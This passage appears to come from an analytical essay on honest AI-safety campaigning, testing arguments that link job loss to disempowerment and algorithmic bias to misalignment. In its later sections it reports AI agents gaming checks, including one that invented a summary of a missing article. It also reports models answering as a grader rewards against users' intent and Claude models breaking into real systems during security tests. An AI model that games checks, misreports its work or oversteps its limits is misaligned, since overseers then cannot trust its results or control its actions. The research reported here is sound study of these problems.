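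Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading someone is no better than lying, all else equal and outside a few special contexts, though many people think it is less bad. In Barber's (2019) reconstruction of her argument, in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, any moral difference would have to lie in the outcome, the motive or the method, but the outcome and motive can be identical, and the choice between a false sentence and a misleading one is a trivial difference in method.

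The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that lying is a distinct wrong because people depend on reliable channels of communication, and explicit words give those channels precision and authority. Barber replies that false insinuation abuses the same channels. He proposes a broader category, dishonesty, which covers saying or insinuating anything one knows to be untrue.

Insinuation is easier to deny, but Barber does not think this makes it more innocent. He compares two shoplifters. One disables the security tag, while the other drops the goods into a bag and, if stopped, claims it was a mistake. The second has a better excuse but has done the same wrong. By this standard, "we never actually said that job loss causes extinction" is a poor defence for campaigners who wanted people to believe it and knew it was false.

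### Arguing from premises one does not hold

Honest speakers can still argue from beliefs they don't share. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the political philosopher John Rawls calls this reasoning from conjecture. The speaker starts from what they take to be other people's basic doctrines and tries to show that those people can accept a political position on their own terms. For example, a nonbeliever might tell religious citizens that they could see toleration as a limit God sets on human liberty. Rawls requires speakers to explain their intentions openly and to state that they do not assert the premises.

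An AI safety campaigner could meet this condition by telling a union, "Jobs are not our main concern. But you believe workers should know what technology their employers plan to use, and this law would give them that information." The union can then check whether the law would do that, even if the union doesn't share the campaigner's fears.

This stretches Rawls's idea beyond its original purpose. He wanted to show people that their doctrines were compatible with constitutional democracy, and he did not apply the duties of public reason to civil society, where campaign groups operate. But the condition of openness makes sense there too, because without it the speaker is only pretending to share the audience's beliefs.

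The legal scholar Schwartzman develops the method and responds to several objections, including doubt about whether an outsider has the authority to reason from someone else's beliefs. That doubt is fair in the case of AI, since a researcher who has never belonged to a union may easily guess its values wrong. If the researcher admits to guessing, the members can correct the mistake.

### Whether the speaker's motive should matter

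A critic could object that the quality of an argument depends on its premises and logic, not on who makes it or why. A sound study showing that traffic fumes are harmful is still sound if a tobacco company paid for it.

Some political philosophers defend a related view, that a law can be justified to different people for entirely different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* calls this "convergence". On this view, a union could back an AI disclosure law to protect its members while a safety group backed it to detect dangerous models, and neither would have to adopt the other's reason. Critics reply that citizens also need assurance that others are committed to reasoning with them in public. *Motive Matters* raises a similar problem for Rawls, since people may take a defensible position when their true reasons for it are unreasonable.

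The objection is right about arguments, because a bad motive cannot make a true premise false. That is why the other four questions leave motive out. But campaigners usually want more from people than agreement with an argument. Someone who reads a leaflet relies on the writer to have chosen the facts fairly, and the writer's main motive is a clue to what the leaflet might leave out.

People who join a campaign let its organisers make later decisions on their behalf. Suppose a government offers to limit advanced AI if the campaign drops its demand for redundancy pay. An organiser who cares mainly about preventing extinction would probably accept, and workers would need to know that before joining.

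If the audience would withdraw its support on learning the speaker's main reason, the link may still be true, but people may have misunderstood what they were supporting. Some people, though, would leave only because they find talk of extinction embarrassing, even if the proposal would do everything they wanted. The speaker then has less of a duty to volunteer the reason, but still shouldn't deny it or imply a different one.

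### A version of the standard from AI safety

*Reframing the AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, deals with the same problem from the campaigner's side. It argues that warnings about artificial general intelligence need a better frame because people lose status when they take them seriously. The frame should be "robust", meaning it is not a lie or mischaracterisation and would withstand minimal scrutiny. It should also be respectable enough for people to support in public and lead them to act in ways that reduce the risk.

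The post suggests treating AI as software. Most people would agree that it is madness to put a program in charge of critical infrastructure if nobody has checked its code or can fix its bugs. The same reasoning supports research into how AI models work. However, a commenter called the frame "dangerously misleading", because developers do not directly program a modern AI system's behaviour, and talk of bugs implies that they know what they want and only need to be more careful. If the commenter is right, minimal scrutiny is not enough.

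The post also considers having campaigners first win acceptance for the software frame and only later discuss AI systems that behave like agents. People who agreed at the first stage would not know the main reason for the campaign. Another commenter expected machine-learning researchers to see through the new vocabulary and decide that believers in AGI were "getting sneaky".

Starting with the simpler case is not dishonest in itself. Teachers do it all the time, but they tell their students that there is more to come. The post's three requirements don't include this kind of disclosure. The case for leaving it out has also weakened, now that so many Americans already worry about extinction.

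### One sentence put through all five questions

An organiser who is mainly worried about AI takeover might show workers at a call centre a petition headed "AI is taking our jobs, and we are losing control of our future." The petition asks for limits on the most powerful AI models.

The heading doesn't specify the harm or the catastrophe. The jobs could be those at this call centre or jobs in general, and "losing control" could mean that workers have less say in how companies behave or that AI systems no longer obey anyone. When a worker asks, the organiser says it means layoffs at call centres and AI systems that nobody can control.

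The "and" suggests that the layoffs lead to the loss of control, but the organiser actually thinks a race between AI companies causes both. This claim about a shared cause has three premises: the race speeds up the replacement of call-centre staff, it leads developers to test their models less, and poorly tested models could one day escape human control. The last premise is the weakest because it is about something that has not happened, so its support has to come from theory and the behaviour of present models.

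Fixing one problem would do little for the other. Limits on the most powerful models might slow the race, but employers could keep replacing staff with the models they already have. A ban on layoffs at call centres would not make developers test their models better. Some workers might still sign if they knew the organiser's main reason. But those who signed to keep their jobs could fairly feel cheated, because none of the petition's demands would protect those jobs.

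An honest version might read: "AI is replacing call-centre workers. We believe the race between AI companies is speeding this up and also pushing them to build systems they may be unable to control. Nobody can be sure they will lose control, but that risk is our main reason for this petition. We are asking for limits on the most powerful systems, though these limits will not stop the layoffs here."

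This version makes a poor slogan, and it will probably collect fewer signatures at the call centre. To get those signatures, the organiser could add a demand that employers consult staff before replacing them with AI, and would then have to campaign for that as well.

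## Testing the link from job loss to human disempowerment

A call-centre worker whose employer replaces her with AI loses both her wage and her power to pressure the company by refusing to work. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the same could happen to nearly everyone, and that governments and whole economies might then stop serving people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyzes several routes to extinction or disempowerment. It defines disempowerment as people losing their practical influence over important decisions, with no realistic means of ever getting it back. Mass unemployment that a later government could reverse would be terrible, but it would not meet this definition.

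### How people could lose influence by degrees

The argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't run without people, since a company needs staff and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

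A government that relies on skilled workers has a reason to fund schools and hospitals even if no one demands them. This reliance also gives people leverage, because workers can strike, officials can resign and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. They have less leverage when someone else can do their jobs. In 1981 the US government dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept many planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work.

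AI could become a substitute for almost everyone. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better and more cheaply will lose customers to one that doesn't, so even reluctant employers come under pressure to replace workers. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to culture, where AI systems can write stories and news and act as companions, leaving people with less influence over what their society believes.

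As institutions need people less, they may drift away from what people want without anyone choosing this. Existing faults could also get worse. For example, a company that already makes money by keeping users hooked on an app could use AI to hook them more effectively.

Changes in the economy, culture and the state would then reinforce one another. If AI companies came to earn most of a country's profits, they could spend some of the money lobbying for lighter regulation, and a government that relied on their taxes would have its own reason to agree. If citizens got most of their news and advice from systems those companies run, opposition might never gather much support. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and that they might eventually be unable to secure even their basic needs.

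*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how many reasonable decisions to delegate to AI can together weaken the institutions through which people object and change course, but denies that dependence necessarily leads to disempowerment. A hospital that uses AI to read scans is still in charge if its doctors can question the results and its managers can change supplier. Anyone who argues that job loss would lead to disempowerment therefore has to show that people would also lose the ability to object and change course.

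### The intelligence curse and oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, about the incentives of powerful people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the introduction, they tell readers, "Yes, that means you'll lose your job," and then warn that the economy will no longer need ordinary people at all.

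The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with valuable natural resources to serve their citizens badly. A government funded by oil does not need a productive population to tax, so it has less reason to educate people or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect AI to put rich countries in the same position, with data centres in place of oil wells. In an earlier essay in *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago argues that past inventions are a poor guide to AGI because the plough and the steam engine made workers more productive, whereas AGI would resemble coal or oil, a source of wealth that a few very rich organisations control.

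Oil states are useful evidence, but some writers exaggerate how poor their citizens are. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are much better off than most of the world's population. The political comparison still holds, because Saudis cannot vote their rulers out, however well off they are.

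Norway, the obvious counterexample, earns a great deal from oil but remains a democracy with generous public services, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. So resource income seems to remove one of a government's reasons to serve its people, but how much that matters seems to depend on the country's other institutions. The comparison may also understate the danger from AI, since every oil state still needs human officials, police and soldiers.

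### An illustration: tax revenue after wages halve

In a hypothetical example, a government collects 100 units of tax, 60 from wages and 40 from other sources. AI then replaces so many workers that the revenue from wages halves. The government can accept the loss or introduce a tax on AI profits that raises 30 units.

| | Before | Wage revenue halves, no new tax | Wage revenue halves, tax on AI profits |
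|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Tax on AI profits | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Other taxes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Share that comes from wages | 60% | 43% | 30% |
| Revenue left if all workers stop work | 40 | 40 | 70 |

The new tax fully restores the budget but not workers' leverage. A general strike would once have cost the government 60% of its revenue, but now it would cost 30%. By this measure, workers have even less leverage than they would without the tax, because a government with only 70 units of revenue would badly need people back in work. AI companies now supply as much revenue as all workers combined, and they can threaten to move abroad.

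The example leaves a lot out. Other taxes would include sales taxes, which fall when people have less to spend. A government also answers to voters, whatever share of its revenue they provide. And workers are better off with the tax, since 30 extra units could pay for pensions, hospitals and unemployment benefit. Still, high government revenue is poor evidence that people have kept their influence, though that is no reason to leave AI profits untaxed.

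*Position* urges governments to pass such a tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Acting early would make the law easier to pass, but a later government could still keep the tax and cut the payments it funds.

Protecting jobs might not protect workers' leverage. If the government paid companies to keep staff they no longer needed, those people would still have wages, but going on strike would put little pressure on the companies. The argument depends on whether institutions need people. Job loss is a sign that institutions need people less, and it does further damage when it takes away their income or their union.

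### What employment data show so far

The most detailed recent evidence on American employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. All the workers were at firms that appeared in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

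They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

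This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed those they had. Young people whose applications go unanswered may never know whether AI was the reason. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. More and less exposed occupations had already begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

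A second study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no such effect on unemployment. It used the US government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with graduates in the previous four years, older graduates and young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to any of these groups. Fairlie and Wu then also counted as unemployed any graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

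The two results can both be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't counted in an exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest effect. Together the studies suggest that AI may be making some careers harder to enter without yet leaving large numbers of people out of work.

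Campaigners more often cite layoff announcements, which are weaker evidence. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 job cuts announced by US employers from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The report comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Employers attributed 142,393 of the cuts, or 21%, to AI, according to the firm's figures in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That was 160% more than a year earlier, even though employers announced far fewer cuts overall.

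An employer may attribute layoffs to AI even when AI has not replaced the workers. The management scholar Peter Cappelli told CFO Brew, in *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, that some announcements of AI-related layoffs are spin: "It's the kind of thing investors want to hear." Another expert in the same article said that a company may cut staff in one product area to pay for AI in another. In that case, spending on AI leads to the layoffs, but no AI system does the work of the people who were laid off.

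Surveys of managers also suggest a smaller effect than the announcements do. In one survey, more than 90% of executives had seen no impact of AI on employment (Tangermann, 2026, *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*). In a McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, while in a later round 14% said that it had (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*). But layoff counts can also understate the effect, because they miss young people whom companies decided not to hire.

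### How far this is from near-complete replacement

The 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on AI equal less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million US jobs. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). An economy in this condition still depends almost entirely on its workers.

Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion holds only if AI replaces nearly everyone, including the officials and soldiers governments rely on. If AI did 80% of all work, the economy would still stop without the people doing the other 20%, and they could use that power to demand concessions. They might use it only for themselves and leave everyone else worse off. Partial replacement could therefore do serious harm by weakening many people politically, but it would not permanently disempower humanity, because some people would still have the means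 to reverse the process.

The employment data are evidence for the first step of the argument, that AI reduces the need for some workers, but they are weak evidence of how far this will go. The speed at which METR found AI models taking on longer software tasks is a better reason to take near-complete replacement seriously. The payroll records stop in June 2026, so they don't reflect the most recent progress. A campaigner arguing that AI could replace almost everyone should therefore rely on the technology's progress rather than this year's layoffs.

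### Objections and replies

People who do not work still have votes and legal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal identity of AI agents, likewise argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. No employer needs pensioners' labour, for example, yet governments are careful not to upset them.

But pensioners live among workers, who have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. The state that protects pensions also depends on human judges, officials and police, any of whom might refuse an unlawful order. If AI systems did those jobs, a leader who wanted to ignore an election would need far fewer people to cooperate. That would make rights easier to take away, but it doesn't show that anyone would do so. Constitutions and democratic habits might hold, and voters could use the power they have now to insist that people stay in charge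 of the army and the courts. Historical evidence can't settle the question, because every rich democracy so far has depended on its people's work.

Economists often object that technology creates new jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in earlier waves of innovation, people's general abilities kept them in work and real wages rose. That happened because each machine left plenty of tasks that people did better. An AI system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do could take the new jobs as well. Some jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them, as in sport or religious ministry. But a government could still collect taxes during a strike by footballers, so jobs like these would preserve people's incomes better than their leverage.

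Adoption could also be slow. Cappelli argues that language models replace single tasks rather than whole roles, and that companies can benefit only after a messy and expensive redesign of their work. Slow adoption does not refute the argument, because people could still lose influence gradually, but it does give them time to pass laws while they still have leverage. A stall in AI progress while institutions still needed people would matter even more, because the process would then stop short of the catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that no such interruption will happen.

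Finally, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would prevent most of the poverty. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Giving citizens shares in AI companies might work better than paying them an income, since shareholders have legal rights and it is harder to confiscate property than to cut a payment. But shareholders would still need courts to enforce those rights.

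The replies about redistribution and voting both assume that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. This is the weakest premise in the argument. Near-complete replacement of workers could follow from continued technical progress, but the claim that institutions would then abandon people for good is a prediction about politics. Its only support is a comparison with oil states, which gives mixed results, and its own plausibility. In the economics paper *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) takes seriously the possibility that AGI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but calls it a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely outcome that would do enormous damage.

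### A catastrophe without misaligned AI

The argument applies even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A company's AI could cut costs, a ministry's AI could process benefit claims and a political party's AI could write persuasive advertisements, and people could still lose their influence because the owners would no longer need them. Carvalho complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic risks of this kind.

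Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a state "misaligned" when it stops producing what people want, which is different from misalignment in an AI system. A campaigner who quotes the word as if it described AI systems would misrepresent an argument about institutions as one about rogue AI.

Job loss is poor evidence about AI takeover, because employers would replace translators whether or not future systems would resist being switched off. If anything, companies will replace people faster with AI that reliably obeys. So completely solving misalignment might not slow gradual disempowerment, and could even speed it up.

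In the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a commenter observed that the series seemed to avoid mentioning extinction. A co-author replied that "The audience is primarily not LessWrong", and that the arguments work with "merely catastrophic risks", which the series mentions many times. That is a fair defence, because readers can judge the economic argument without holding a view on extinction. It wouldn't be if the series had used job loss to persuade them that AI would kill everyone.

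PauseAI warns that people who no longer do the work may lose their "seat at the table", which is a short version of the gradual disempowerment argument. Its page also warns about systems that their own builders cannot control, and that claim needs different evidence. A campaigner who wanted to claim only what job loss can support might write: "AI may already be making it harder for some young people to get hired. If it one day replaced nearly all of us, governments would have less reason to listen to us, even if every AI system did as it was told."

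## Testing the link from biased systems to misaligned ones

The argument about job loss holds even if every AI system does what its owner asks, but arguments about bias often start from systems that do something their makers did not want, so they seem to directly support concerns about misalignment. A campaigner might write, "AI already denies care to Black patients because its developers can't make it do what they mean. What happens when it runs everything?"

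There is a serious argument for linking biased systems to misaligned ones. Developers train a system by adjusting it to score well on a measure, called its objective. They often can't measure what they want, so they use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes with it. The system can then score well on the proxy and still fail at the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. It compares this program with language models that work out what a grader will reward and do that instead of what the developer intended. In both cases the system "tracks an undesirable proxy". If a biased medical algorithm has the same fault as a dangerous AI agent, its bias could be an early warning of that danger.

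### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex conditions. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to help choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

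The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the algorithm had treated equally sick patients equally, the Black share of the patients put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

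The algorithm did not use race. Its manufacturer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm correctly predicted lower spending on Black patients, and the hospital took this to mean that they needed less care.

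Two invented patients show why better predictions would not have helped. Carol and Denise each have four chronic conditions and need the same care. Carol's care will cost $9,000 next year, but Denise's will cost only $7,200 because she lives two bus rides from the clinic and misses appointments. The programme admits anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, so perfectly accurate predictions would admit Carol and exclude Denise.

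A crude algorithm that uses only diagnoses predicts $8,100 for both women. Each prediction is off by $900, but the algorithm admits them both. A more accurate algorithm also uses past bills and predicts $9,000 for Carol and $7,200 for Denise. Both predictions are exactly right, but it no longer admits Denise. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the real case to study which information an algorithm should have when its objective is only a proxy.

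Changing the objective did help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the same kind of records and changed only the outcome being predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a combined measure of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%.

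Developers can easily miss a fault like this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from a proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

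### An agent that satisfied the check instead of the user

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave AI agents a set of office tasks, each described in its own file. One task was to summarise an article, but its file was blank. The instructions said that a program would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right format.

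Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, found the blank file, read the checking program, and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist. In another test, agents that had not met a sales quota could reach it by recording sales that did not count.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call this specification gaming, which they define as a high-scoring action that developers or users did not intend. Every leading model they tested did it at least sometimes in most of their eight settings. The tests were artificial and made cheating easy, so they cannot show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

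### The two cases side by side

| | Health-care algorithm | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What people wanted | Extra care for the patients who needed it most | A true summary, or a report that the article was missing |
| What the objective measured | The cost of next year's care | Whether every task had an answer in the right format |
| Data | Spending records that reflected unequal access to care | A blank file |
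| Choice of actions | None beyond producing a score, which hospital staff acted on | The agent read files, ran commands and wrote a false summary |
| Who could notice | Researchers who could compare scores with patients' health, but no patient acting alone | Anyone who opened the blank file or read the agent's log |
| What greater capability changes | Cost predictions become more exact and the harm remains | The agent can find more ways to pass the check, including some that people would miss |

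The cases are most alike in their objectives. In each one, someone specified a measure that didn't fully capture what people wanted, and the system did well on that measure.

The health-care algorithm and an agent differ most in the actions they can take. The algorithm could only produce a score, however accurate it became. An agent can do whatever its tools allow, so a wrong objective may lead to actions that nobody considered when setting the objective. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards successful reasoning. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%, partly because some of the models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before they were trained this way.

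An agent may also have information about what people want and still act against their wishes. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated on a programming task and, when asked whether its plan fitted the user's intention, answered "no" ten times out of ten. The health-care algorithm, by contrast, had no information about what the hospital wanted.

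Højmark and colleagues describe an unfinished OpenAI model that was asked for a random odd number but also given a stray note indicating that a grader would reward even ones. It replied with 4. They also tested successive versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly did what it had learned the grader would reward, even when users or developers wanted the opposite. This behaviour is much closer to what people fear about misalignment than a skewed risk score is, though OpenAI did not release those versions to the public.

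The cases also differ in how people can correct them. Once the manufacturer knew about the bias, it could choose a better outcome for the algorithm to predict, and nothing about the algorithm hindered this change. METR warns that if developers of agents penalise only the cheating they detect, they may end up with a model whose cheating is harder to see.

### Bias without a wrong objective

The health-care algorithm is an unusually good case for linking bias to misalignment, because so much of the harm came from its objective. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) lists the choice of a biased proxy as only one of several sources of bias.

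Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to predict who will repay a loan, and local employers pay one group less for the same work. Members of that group will miss more payments, so the bank will reject more of them even if the predictions are perfect. The algorithm has the objective the bank intended and the bank's records are accurate, but the injustice in wages carries over into lending.

Missing information can have a similar effect. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) explains how uncertainty makes it hard to identify equally qualified applicants from different groups. For example, a bank that has only short credit histories for recent immigrants may refuse many who would have repaid. It could treat them worse than other applicants even if it had chosen exactly the right outcome to predict.

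Other bias is deliberate. A landlord could pay a developer for a program that rejects tenants with foreign-sounding names. The program would do what its developer and owner intended, so by the usual definition it would not be misaligned. Better control over AI would help this landlord discriminate more reliably. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) distinguish what a designer wants from what society wants by giving each a separate objective.

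Bias does not require a system that pursues goals, or even a computer. A hospital clerk who ranked patients by their expected bills would have produced much the same disparity by hand. It would be odd to treat the clerk's list as evidence that a system might escape human control, and the health-care algorithm is closer to that list than to an AI agent.

### Aligned with whose values?

Some scholars define alignment broadly enough to include all of these cases. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (2025) describes social bias as a form of the general alignment problem, which it defines as making AI behave in line with society's values and expectations. Under this definition, the landlord's program is misaligned even if it does exactly what the landlord tells it to. But the link is then true only by definition, as it is under the broadest conception of AI safety.

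Defining alignment this way also raises the question of whose values count. The same paper, citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel, stresses that people must decide where to guide AI as well as how. *Desired behaviors* (2025) gives a more critical account, in which researchers turned the gaps between what they train models to do and how people judge the results into a single ethical and technical problem. Critics from AI ethics can reasonably object that calling a system "aligned" makes a political choice sound like an engineering result.

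The health-care algorithm, for example, predicted cost, which made sense for a hospital that wanted to save money but gave patients who wanted care a sensible reason to object. Even the repaired version combined health with cost, so somebody still had to decide how much weight to give each. A campaigner who calls the original fault "misalignment" may lead readers to expect a technical fix for what is partly a dispute about who should get care.

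Safety researchers can reasonably reply that people can reject some behaviour without agreeing on a full set of values. The hospital's managers and patients may disagree about who should get extra care, but none of them wants an agent to invent the results of a missing scan. And even if they agreed on whose values should count, they would still need a way to make AI systems follow those values.

That gives people who work on discrimination a reason to care about control, but it doesn't show that control would reduce discrimination, since the landlord already controls his program.

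### Narrow training that produces broad misbehaviour

Some experiments provide better evidence about misalignment than any biased risk score. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave alarming answers to ordinary questions. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband.

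The retrained model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, while the original gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect almost disappeared in weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes the answers as "clearly not aligned with human values", and few people would ask whose values they violate.

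The control experiments matter most. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content. Other researchers have got similar results by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of reward hacking (gaming a score).

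*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes narrow training as eroding a model's existing safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had never received such training.

These experiments show that a narrow fault in training can spread to behaviour nobody trained, which makes it harder for developers to predict what a model will do. They do not show a model pursuing a plan. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from reward hacking. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also finds that some questions draw out much more of it than others.

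Training on biased decisions might make a model broadly misaligned, but insecure code and dangerous advice are poor substitutes for a hospital's spending records in testing this. The records were accurate, and no user had received a harmful answer in place of a helpful one. If models generalize from the apparent intention behind their training data, these records gave them little to generalize from. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues do cite experiments in which models learned to amplify biases because the reward was easy to exploit, but in those cases the flawed reward caused the bias.

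### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

The strongest recent evidence comes from accidents outside the laboratory. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

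After Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it still regarded the incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

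In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up that line of attack only when the evidence was unambiguous.

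Here a capable system pursuing a narrow task took harmful actions that nobody intended, despite many signs that it should stop. That result is more likely if capable agents tend to put finishing a task ahead of respecting its limits, so it is some evidence that they do.

This evidence should not extend the concern to an AI takeover. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide their actions. One of the other models stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns. All the models had instructions to break into something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products.

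Newer models also did not always behave worse. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because a model that treated the test as a simulation would be correct. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

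Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how readily they cross boundaries. It has some experimental support for a connection. A version of Claude deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's ordinary models did so. An agent that invents a summary to pass a check may therefore be better evidence about dangerous behaviour than the trivial result suggests.

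*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure by leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These failures occurred in test scenarios, so they are weaker evidence about real use than the Anthropic incidents, but they make it harder to dismiss those incidents as the result of one badly configured test.

Anthropic calls the models' selective reading of evidence "biased reasoning", which has nothing to do with race or gender. A leaflet that put "Anthropic admits its AI was biased" beside the health-care algorithm would use Anthropic's own word to suggest a false connection. The word "misalignment" can be misread just as easily. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the health-care case as "a misalignment between target and proxy", meaning that cost was a poor measure of need,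 not that the algorithm had aims of its own.

### The claim that survives

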